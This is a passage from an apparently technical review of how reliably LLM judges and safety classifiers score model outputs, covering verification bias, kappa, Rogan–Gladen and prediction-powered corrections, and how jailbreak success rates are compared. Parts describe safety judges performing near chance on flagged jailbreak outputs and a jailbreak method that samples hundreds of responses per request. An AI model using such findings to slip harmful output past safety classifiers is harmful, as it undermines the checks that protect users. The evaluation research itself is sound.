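The researchers then tested four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier. On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, the judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

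Judge accuracy varied with the evaluated model. On one attack, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. The balanced subset has about 137 outputs per combination of model and attack, so the standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points. This gap alone is weak evidence that accuracy depends on the model, but average accuracy also differed between models, and outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

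Moving the threshold would not have helped much. The probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful output from Llama higher than a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Random scoring would give 0.50.

Accuracy also differed between categories of harm and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the average accuracy to 70%. The researchers chose those requests using the same labels, so some of the improvement is probably regression to the mean and would disappear with new outputs.

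Agreement among the judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. On several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Their errors also overlapped strongly. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on outputs that the other three all got wrong.

### Labelling only flagged outputs

The near-chance result covers only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers labelled no others. They explain that most attacks fail, especially when one attack makes thousands of attempts, so labelling the refusals would have used up the budget on outputs that people and judges both consider safe.

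The filter removes the easy refusals and keeps the harmless outputs that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged as harmful. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, other judges will flag those outputs too. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. A first judge flags 720 outputs, of which 160 (22%) are harmful, and the evaluator uses those 720 to test a second judge.

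| | Outputs the first judge flagged | All outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 200 |
| Harmful, and the second judge flags them | 128 (80%) | 138 (69%) |
| Harmless | 560 | 9,800 |
| Harmless, and the second judge clears them | 168 (30%) | 9,310 (95%) |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 55% | 82% |

The same judge is close to chance on the flagged outputs but fairly accurate on the full set. The filtered test overestimates its sensitivity because the labellers never see the 40 harmful outputs that the first judge missed. For the same reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how many harmful outputs its four judges would miss overall. The paper's specificity figures also overstate how often those judges raise false alarms about ordinary refusals.

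Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of prostate screening, in which doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood test is above a threshold, so few men below it learn whether they have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when doctors verify only positive results, the test's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low.

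One audit shows how much agreement can depend on which outputs people label. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 93 of 100 randomly drawn responses. For selected types of input, the annotator also checked 25 responses that the judge had labelled as either safe or failing to understand the request, and agreed on only 15.

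Labelling only flagged outputs can still show how often the flags are wrong. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people read 500 answers that a small judge had classified as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. This check does not show how many refusals the judge missed.

### One accepted sample out of many

When an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any one of its samples, the errors that matter are those among flagged outputs. In the invented example, the second judge clears 95% of harmless outputs, yet 490 of the 628 outputs it flags are harmless. False alarms accumulate with the number of attempts, as in the earlier calculation of at-least-one rates, so they inflate the measured success rate most for attacks that draw many samples.

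*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged outputs that people considered harmful. Among the attacks compared in the case it highlights, the sampling-heavy one had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The selection problem doesn't invalidate this part of the study, although the correction doesn't count harmful outputs that the judge missed.

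The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five flagged outputs would include at least one harmful one about 70% of the time, and ten would do so about 91% of the time. But outputs for the same request are not independent. If the model never complies with a request, every flag is false, however many the evaluator collects.

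### Validations that found strong agreement

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, also studied answers to harmful requests, but labelled a random sample that included ordinary refusals. Two people read 185 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. After the researchers settled the few disagreements, Claude Haiku 5.5 matched the labels on 182 responses for whether the model refused and on 178 for whether it gave unsafe help.

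For unsafe help, the reported figures imply these counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: unsafe | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Human label: not unsafe | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 165 | 185 |

The judge's sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 96%, both far better than for flagged outputs. Its errors were still mostly false positives, so the judged rate of unsafe help was 10.8%, a third higher than the human rate of 8.1%. The sample had only 15 unsafe responses, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 68% to nearly 100%.

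A judge can agree almost perfectly with a human when the criterion is a checkable fact. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge statistical analyses written by 11 models, including Opus 4.8. One criterion was whether the code estimated the intended quantity, such as a child's risk of harm if an agency does not intervene. The rubric specified which procedures were acceptable. The judge agreed with one of the paper's authors on all 250 responses in the first validation sample and on 104 of 105 in a later sample from newer models.

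Newer judges don't fully explain such results. Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges that did badly on flagged outputs, agreed with people on 94.8% of answers in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. The judge was the same, so the difference must come from the outputs, the criterion or the labels. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 judges, including older open-weight models such as Llama 3 70B, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

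Agreement between judges and human labels can vary by criterion, even on the same answers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on answers to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement between their majority vote and clinical labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" and 0.34 for "Embellishes". A referral to help is usually easy to identify in the text, while embellishment is a matter of degree. Overall, the majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge.

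### Raw agreement and kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected agreement is what two raters would reach if they kept their pass rates but assigned passes at random. It is very high when almost everything passes. In the later sample of *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the judge also decided whether each response described its own code accurately. It agreed with the human label on 102 of 105 responses, but kappa was 0 because the judge passed every response, including the three that the human rater failed. Three failures are too few to measure specificity. A judge that catches 63% of failures would still miss all three about 5% of the time.

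Rare behaviours produce the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues had two judges check 2,691 responses from GPT-5.4-mini for unsafe help. The judges agreed on 99.2% of the responses, but kappa was 0.081. One judge flagged 5 responses and the other 19, with one in common, so their unsafe rates differed almost fourfold.

Kappa can also make a good judge look poor. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a kappa of 0.80 when half the generations succeed, but only 0.43 when 5% do. A kappa measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the judge's performance on another with a different success rate. Kappa also does not show whether the judge's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives, which can be seen from the four counts in a table of human labels against judge verdicts.

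### How well people agree with each other

Recent studies often report that a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The meaning of this result depends on how much the people agree. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) asked five experts to assess models' scientific submissions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people look for undesirable behaviour in models' responses, and *PRBench* (2025) used detailed expert rubrics for professional tasks.

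| Study | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, unsafe help | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *PRBench* | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The judge in *PRBench* agrees with the experts as much as they agree with each other. That agreement is still lower than the agreement between Zhou and colleagues' judge and its human labels. When a criterion is vague, a judge can reach human-level agreement while its true error rates remain unknown.

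Physicians can disagree substantially when grading medical answers, even with a rubric. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians applying the same criteria agreed on 75.6% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.51. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that on HealthBench, the English-language benchmark on which JHealthBench-L is based, Gemma 4 31B matched physicians' labels slightly better than other physicians did (macro-F1 of 0.698 versus 0.672).

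*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these labels from 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, so replacing unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly help. Disagreement was concentrated in borderline answers. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, but missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Clearer test cases might therefore improve the labels somewhat, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variance.

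Errors in human labels can make a perfect judge look too willing to pass answers. Suppose every HealthBench case has a correct label, and physicians make independent mistakes at the same rate on successes and failures. If each physician were wrong on about 13% of cases, two physicians would disagree on about 22%. Physicians mark 77% of cases as passes, so the true pass rate would be about 86%. A perfect judge would then agree with 98% of the physicians' passes but only 53% of their fails, because nearly half of those fails would be mistakes.

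The same problem could affect Jain and colleagues' results, since invalid feedback was rare. If their experts had mislabelled 3% of the feedback, a perfect judge would appear to catch only 62% of the invalid feedback. The experts would need to have mislabelled about 6% of the feedback for label errors alone to bring that figure below 25%.

Researchers often discard cases on which people disagree, which makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases that may also be hard for judges. In *Hippo* (2026), two people checked 200 web-agent runs and agreed on 195. The researchers dropped the five disagreements and one inconclusive run, and the judge matched 183 of the remaining 194 labels (94.3%). Counting all six dropped runs as judge errors would lower this to 91.5%. In a study where people disagree on a fifth of the cases, discarding them could hide a much larger share of the judge's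 errors.

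## Correcting a judged rate with a small labelled sample

An evaluator who has compared a judge with human labels knows roughly how often the judge wrongly passes or fails an answer. They can use these error rates to estimate the true success rate from the judged one, although uncertainty in the labels also makes the corrected estimate uncertain.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The judged-rate equation says that P = (1 − specificity) + p × J, where P is the judged rate, p the true rate and J Youden's J. Solving it for p gives

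p = (P + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Judge A, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, gave the recipe model a judged rate of 0.41. The formula turns this into (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.30, which is the true rate. It also turns judge B's judged rate of 0.245 into 0.30.

Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J. If chance moves judge A's pass rate by 0.07, the corrected rate moves by 0.10. With a J of 0.20, it would move by 0.35.

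The correction can therefore make the estimate less accurate when there are few generations. With ten recipes, judge A's raw pass rate is typically 0.19 away from the true rate, counting both its bias and its sampling error. The corrected rate has no bias if the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, but its typical error is 0.22. The corrected rate becomes more accurate than the raw rate at about 21 recipes. Fiedler cites a 2003 veterinary paper in which Greiner also points out that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

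The formula can also give impossible rates. If judge A passed only one recipe in ten, the corrected rate would be −0.14. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items missing from a shop's catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A judge that misses most failures may flag none even when some occurred. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. Where the judge flagged some faults, the correction suggested a true rate three to six times the flagged rate, which the paper treats as an order of magnitude only. Where it flagged none, the paper concludes that human labels are needed to put an upper limit on the true rate. That is right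 if the judge's sensitivity to the fault is unknown. If labels had already shown a sensitivity of 0.2 to that fault, zero flags in 1,000 transactions would limit the true rate to about 1.5%.

### Intervals that include the labels' uncertainty

In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for this. With n judged generations, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

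[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The first term is the sampling error of the judged rate, and the other two come from the calibration set. Before computing the interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind both sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the counts behind the judged rate. Without this step, a judge that got eight out of eight labelled failures right would have an estimated specificity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty.

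If judge A scores 1,000 recipes and the calibration set has 100 successes and 100 failures, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.048 and a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.39. The raw rate has a standard error of only 0.016 but is centred on 0.41. Judging a million more recipes would reduce the corrected rate's standard error only to 0.042, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled failures.

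Lee and colleagues therefore recommend an uneven split of the labels:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/P − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For judge A, the rule gives a ratio of about 2 failures to 1 success, and labelling 134 failures and 66 successes lowers the standard error to 0.044. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge. The best ratio for judge A is about 3 to 1, but it would lower the standard error only slightly further, to 0.043. To apply the rule, the evaluator first labels a small pilot set, for example ten failures and ten successes, to get rough error rates for the judge.

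An evaluator cannot know whether a generation is a success until someone has labelled it. The evaluator might collect extra failures by taking answers from a weaker model or by damaging good ones, but the judge's error rates on those may differ from its error rates on the answers under test. Using the judge's verdict to choose which generations to label would distort the estimates of both error rates, as it does in studies that label only flagged outputs.

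Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time in simulations with 200 labels and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except near the true rate at which the judge's errors cancel. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

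*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether two criticisms of a scientific paper made the same point, for 65,704 pairs. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, giving a J of 0.84. The researchers computed intervals by repeatedly resampling the papers and redrawing the two error rates. They note that the labelled set had no pairs in which both criticisms came from people, so the correction for those pairs relies on an untested assumption.

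With fewer labels, the interval can be too wide to show whether two rates differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two experimental conditions separately, using 48 labelled rows for each. The interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197.

### When labels alone do better

People can label a random sample of the generations under test, rather than a calibration set, and report the fraction that succeeded. This fraction has no judge bias, and with 200 labels and a true rate of 0.30, its standard error is 0.032. Using the 200 labels to calibrate judge A gives a Rogan–Gladen estimate with a standard error of 0.038, even with unlimited verdicts, so an evaluator would do better to report the labelled fraction and not use judge A.

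Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is better. If sensitivity and specificity are both q, verdicts are unlimited and there are many labels, the condition is

p(1 − p) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected judge is more precise than labels alone |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 to 0.94 |

The judge must score above about 0.854 on both measures to help at any true rate. It helps least for rare behaviours, because a labelled sample with few successes already gives a fairly precise rate. Lee and colleagues evaluated several current judges on Chatbot Arena data, and none fell inside the favourable region, although the stronger ones came closer.

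These conditions apply to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Another way of combining the same labels and verdicts avoids being worse than the labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and others introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. It starts from the labels and uses the judge's scores only to adjust for chance in which generations were labelled.

1. Have the judge score every generation, and have people label a random part of them.
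2. Take the mean of the trusted labels.
3. Subtract the judge's pass rate on the labelled part from its pass rate on all the generations.
4. Multiply this difference by a weight and add it to the mean of the labels.

Suppose judge A scores 1,000 recipes, and people label 200 of them and find that 64 succeed, a success rate of 0.32. The judge passes 44% of the labelled recipes but 41% of all 1,000, which suggests the labelled recipes are slightly better than the rest. With a weight of 0.61 on this difference, the corrected estimate is 0.32 + 0.61 × (0.41 − 0.44) = 0.30.

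The judge's bias cancels because it affects both pass rates. If the judge passed every output, both pass rates would be 1, and the estimate would be the mean of the labels.

The original method uses a weight of about 1. A tuned version, PPI++, uses the weight that minimises the variance. That weight is the share of outputs passed by the judge that are truly successful, minus the share of outputs failed by the judge that are truly successful. For judge A, this is 0.66 − 0.05 = 0.61. The table compares the methods for judge A with 200 random labels and unlimited verdicts.

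| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.038 |
| Labels alone | 0.032 |
| PPI | 0.028 |
| PPI++ | 0.025 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is better than chance but not perfect. It also proves that PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible for a broad class of estimators. Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than PPI because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct information they contain about the success rate.

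Their simulations used 2,000 answers, of which people had labelled 20, 100 or 200. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. A sample of only 20 labels may contain about three successes, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, as the labelled sample. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

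| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 0.96 wide covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. PPI++ is clearly better, but the comparison omits the mean of the human labels alone. The usual formula gives that mean an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide for 41 to 49 votes. The judges were so weak that nearly all the information came from the human labels.

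### Labels from somewhere else

The conference summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes PPI-style calibration as "often, though not always, more reliable" for a given number of labels. Lee and colleagues report that it fails when the labelled generations are not a random sample of those under test.

Suppose the labels come from an older set of recipes, half of which succeeded. Judge A passed 55% of that set, and it passes 41% of the new recipes. Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.30, because it uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old set. PPI gives 0.50 + (0.41 − 0.55) = 0.36, and PPI++, whose best weight on the old set is 0.71, gives 0.40. In a simulation that held the true rate at 0.5 and varied the calibration set's success rate from 0.25 to 0.75, Lee and colleagues also found that Rogan–Gladen was the only correction that stayed unbiased.

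This makes Rogan–Gladen attractive to a team that tests a new model every month. The team could label one set of answers, then correct the judged success rate of every later model without labelling more. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers.

### One calibration set for two models

Fiedler first tested that assumption in simulations of two models whose true success rates differed by 0.05. Sensitivity and specificity were equal, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate used one model's calibration labels for both models.

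In the first set of simulations, the judge's J was always 0.05 higher on the second model, while its overall level varied. Intervals from shared calibration contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and much less often at low J. In the second set, J was 0.3 on the first model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on the second. At the largest gap, shared calibration was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed near 95% coverage as J varied and was comparatively stable as the gap widened.

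The algebra explains why. When two models share a specificity, it cancels from the difference between their corrected rates, which becomes the difference in judged rates divided by J. The division magnifies any part of the judged difference that comes from the judge. For one model corrected with another's error rates, the bias is

[p × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − p) × (difference in specificity)] / J

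where p is the model's true rate, each difference is the model's own value minus the borrowed one, and J is the borrowed value. PPI offers no escape here. Fiedler shows that the only weight that makes it unbiased with another model's labels is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The test on real data used MMLU-Pro, the set of difficult multiple-choice questions on which raw verdicts had misranked two models. The judge saw each question and the model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler calibrated on a random third of the questions. For shared calibration, Fiedler used only the labels for Qwen 2.5 7B, treating it as an established model and Gemma 3 12B as a new one.

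The table gives the results for biology, where the true difference was 0.048 and Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
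| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error of the raw verdicts, and its interval still excluded zero. Most of the added error came from the difference in sensitivity, which was 0.99 for Qwen and 0.75 for Gemma. The bias formula predicts that applying Qwen's error rates would lower Gemma's estimated accuracy from 0.77 to about 0.31, and the actual estimate was 0.24.

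PPI++ got the sign of the gap right but overstated its size, and with twice as many labels its interval excluded the true value. A likely cause is an unlucky split between the calibration questions and the rest. Because J is near zero here, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels, so its estimate would be too high if Gemma happened to do better on the calibration questions. All the PPI++ estimates in biology share one split, and their intervals treat it as fixed.

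In the other subjects, the warning signs were not always visible. In mathematics, the models were nearly tied and J did not differ clearly between them, yet shared calibration gave −0.089 and −0.057 with the two judges, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave −0.009 and −0.008.

In law, the raw verdicts put the difference in accuracy between the model and Mistral Large at 0.025, close to the true 0.026. But they more than doubled both models' accuracies, giving 0.72 and 0.70 when the true values were 0.33 and 0.31. The difference was nearly right because the two errors happened to be almost the same size, so an evaluator who checked only the difference would have missed them.

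Fiedler recommends that evaluators state whether the models shared a calibration set, and report intervals for each model's J and for the difference. Checking that the judge treats a new model like the old one requires labels for the new model, so it cancels much of the labelling work saved by sharing a calibration set.

### When labels are very scarce

With a few dozen labels, estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity can be far from the true values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of these errors by restricting how far the judge's error rates can move.

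They start with maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. Each labelled generation is one of four types: a success the judge passes (with probability p × sensitivity), a success it fails, a failure it passes, or a failure it fails. An unlabelled generation shows only a pass, with probability P, or a fail. The method chooses the values of the true rate p, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all these counts together. For large samples, this is as precise as PPI++.

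Shen and colleagues restrict the search to a 75% Bayesian interval for each of the judge's error rates, computed from the labelled data. If the judge passes 18 of 20 labelled successes, for example, the search considers sensitivities from about 0.78 to 0.94. This prevents the search from choosing an implausible sensitivity because it fits the thousands of unlabelled verdicts slightly better. The intervals narrow as more labels are added.

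The constraint reduces variance but can add bias. If an interval excludes the true error rate, the estimate has a bias that more unlabelled verdicts will not remove. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single, slightly wrong value. With little data, the lower variance outweighs the bias. As the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, the variance shrinks but the bias remains, so the unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate. For rare behaviours, an error in the false-pass rate matters most. At a true rate of 5%, it biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

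On toxic comments and on answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, the constraint lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to roughly 10% more labels. Splitting the data by the judge's confidence and fitting separate error rates in each group helped more, lowering the squared error by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 43% more labels, mostly when labels were scarcest. The theory does not fully cover the method, because it uses the same labels to set the constraints and then again in the fit.

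### Modelling the judge's biases by regression

Rogan–Gladen and PPI correct a rate without explaining why it was wrong. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression that estimates the judge's biases and the models' quality at the same time. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a version of it would be

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader + model + (grader × model) + item + (grader × item)

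The regression estimates each term from the data and treats human labellers as graders too. The *grader* term measures how lenient each grader is. The *grader × model* term shows whether a judge is especially generous to one model's answers, such as its own, and the *grader × item* term shows whether it is unusually strict or lenient on a particular question. Another term can measure the effect of an answer's length. The estimates are Bayesian, so each comes with a range of plausible values.

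When there are several human graders and several judges, the regression can treat each grader's leniency as a draw from a distribution for its group. A grader with few scores then gets an estimate close to the group's average. This method, called *partial pooling*, prevents a handful of scores from making a grader look extremely harsh.

The regression can also separate noise from consistent differences in strictness between graders, which an agreement statistic cannot. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between people and judges was below zero. Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency from the regression's predictions and recalculated alpha. It rose substantially, because most of the disagreement was a consistent difference in strictness. A later version of the paper, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presents such "what if" calculations as a way to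 avoid rerunning the evaluation.

All the examples use simulated data, so they show only what the method can recover when its assumptions hold. A single leniency term can also give wrong estimates if a judge is more lenient with some models than others. For a model with a true rate of 0.30, Judge A's judged rate is 0.41, a shift of 0.48 in log-odds. For a model with a true rate of 0.60, its judged rate is 0.62, and subtracting the same shift gives an estimate of 0.50. The *grader × model* term would fix this, but estimating it takes human labels for each model, which a shared calibration set was supposed to avoid.

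### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how much any correction could gain. For pass-or-fail data, they prove that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight, if it treats the judge as a black box. Compared with labels alone, the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

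1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true outcomes. For judge A at a true rate of 0.30, ρ² is 0.43 and the factor is 1.74, so 200 labels are worth about 350. More verdicts cannot raise this limit.

Their main theorem applies when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Such a judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model fails, so its mistakes tend to obscure the model's failures.

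The same judge can be more useful for evaluating a weaker model. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 multiplies the effective number of labels by 2.8 for a model that succeeds half the time, but by only 1.6 for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still not reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a judge ignores the answers and passes a random 90% of them. For a model with a true success rate of 90%, its verdicts are right 82% of the time and its judged rate has no bias. But the verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct, so an evaluator who did not already know the true rate would need just as many labels as without the judge.

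Dorner and colleagues measured the factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. It stayed below two except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Replacing pass-or-fail verdicts with the judge's probabilities raised the factor somewhat, but it still stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model.

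Checking an answer may be easier than producing one, and a judge that is more accurate than the model raises the theorem's limit. For example, a judge with a detailed rubric may spot a missing quantity in a recipe more reliably than the model includes it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. The theorem also covers only unbiased methods, so it does not apply to the constrained likelihood of Shen and colleagues, but the gains they report from the constraint alone are small.

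### Why an average is easier to correct than one item

All these methods correct an average over many items. The corrected average can be right while the corrected rate for every item is wrong, because a judge's errors cluster on particular items.

Suppose the recipe model has a true rate of 0.30 on every item in a benchmark. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.90 on every item, but its specificity varies between items and averages 0.80. It rejects every bad recipe on four-fifths of the items and passes every bad recipe on the rest, perhaps those where the model uses spelt.

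| | Share of items | True rate | Judged rate | After Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items without the blind spot | 80% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Items with the blind spot | 20% | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The correction makes the average exactly right, but it makes a nearly correct rate much worse for the first group of items and gives an impossible rate for the second. An at-least-one rate has the same problem because the evaluator calculates it for each item before averaging.

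Real judges make more errors on some cases than on others. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge was wrong on 2% of labelled cases from a film catalogue and 22% of those from Amazon. Messing's judges likewise disagreed mostly about particular answers.

Correcting one item's rate requires the judge's error rates on that item, and few items have enough labels to estimate them. Spreading 200 labels evenly over 100 items gives only two per item. If both labelled outputs are successes, they can't be used to estimate the judge's specificity on that item.

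Estimating the rate for each item takes far more labels than estimating the benchmark average. At a true rate of 0.30, 84 randomly chosen labels give the benchmark average a standard error of about 0.05. The same precision on each of 100 items would take 8,400 labels, or about 4,800 with PPI++ and judge A. That is about 48 labelled recipes per item, which would give a standard error of 0.066 without any judge.

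Clustering also affects the interval around the average. Lee and colleagues' formula treats the labels as independent, but ten labels from one item may all show the same judge error. Spreading the labels over many items gives a better estimate of the judge's average error rates. The study of scientific reviews partly addressed this by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, but it still redrew the judge's error rates as if the labels were independent.

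Grouping similar items is a compromise. Lee and colleagues suggest, for example, estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, then correcting each group's rate and averaging the results. Shen and colleagues group items by the judge's confidence. In the example above, grouping would work perfectly if the evaluator knew which recipes used spelt, but it would not help if both kinds of item were mixed in every group. Each group also needs enough labels of its own.

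Partial pooling could in principle extend the regression of Dubois and colleagues to items with few labels, by pulling the judge's estimated error rates on those items towards the average. This helps with ordinary items but hides unusual ones, since an item with two labels would get nearly the average correction even if the judge scored its answers very inaccurately. The item-level example from Dubois and colleagues avoids this problem because it has only four items, each with 50 answers scored by every grader.

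## What published evaluations report about samples and judges

To compare or correct a published success rate, readers need to know what counted as a success, how many outputs the model generated for each item and how often the judge was wrong. Publications often omit some of this. The consequences are easiest to see in studies of jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

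These studies report an *attack success rate*, which is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as successful, rather than the share of attacks that work. Each request may get one attempt or hundreds. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined several published comparisons of these rates and repeated some of the experiments.

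### One success in 392 samples against a single sample

In 2023 Huang and others compared two jailbreak methods, Generation Exploitation and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from the same year. They reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. The two methods did not get the same number of attempts:

- For Generation Exploitation, the researchers drew 8 responses per request in each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a separate judge passed or failed it.
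- For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they drew one response per request, and the judge passed or failed that.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 0.89 as the share of requests with at least one successful response, because selecting the response with the scoring model gave only a slightly lower rate than selecting it with the judge. With 392 samples, a request that the model complies with 1% of the time has a 98% chance of counting as a success. If every request had the same probability of compliance, 0.56% per sample would produce a rate of 0.89.

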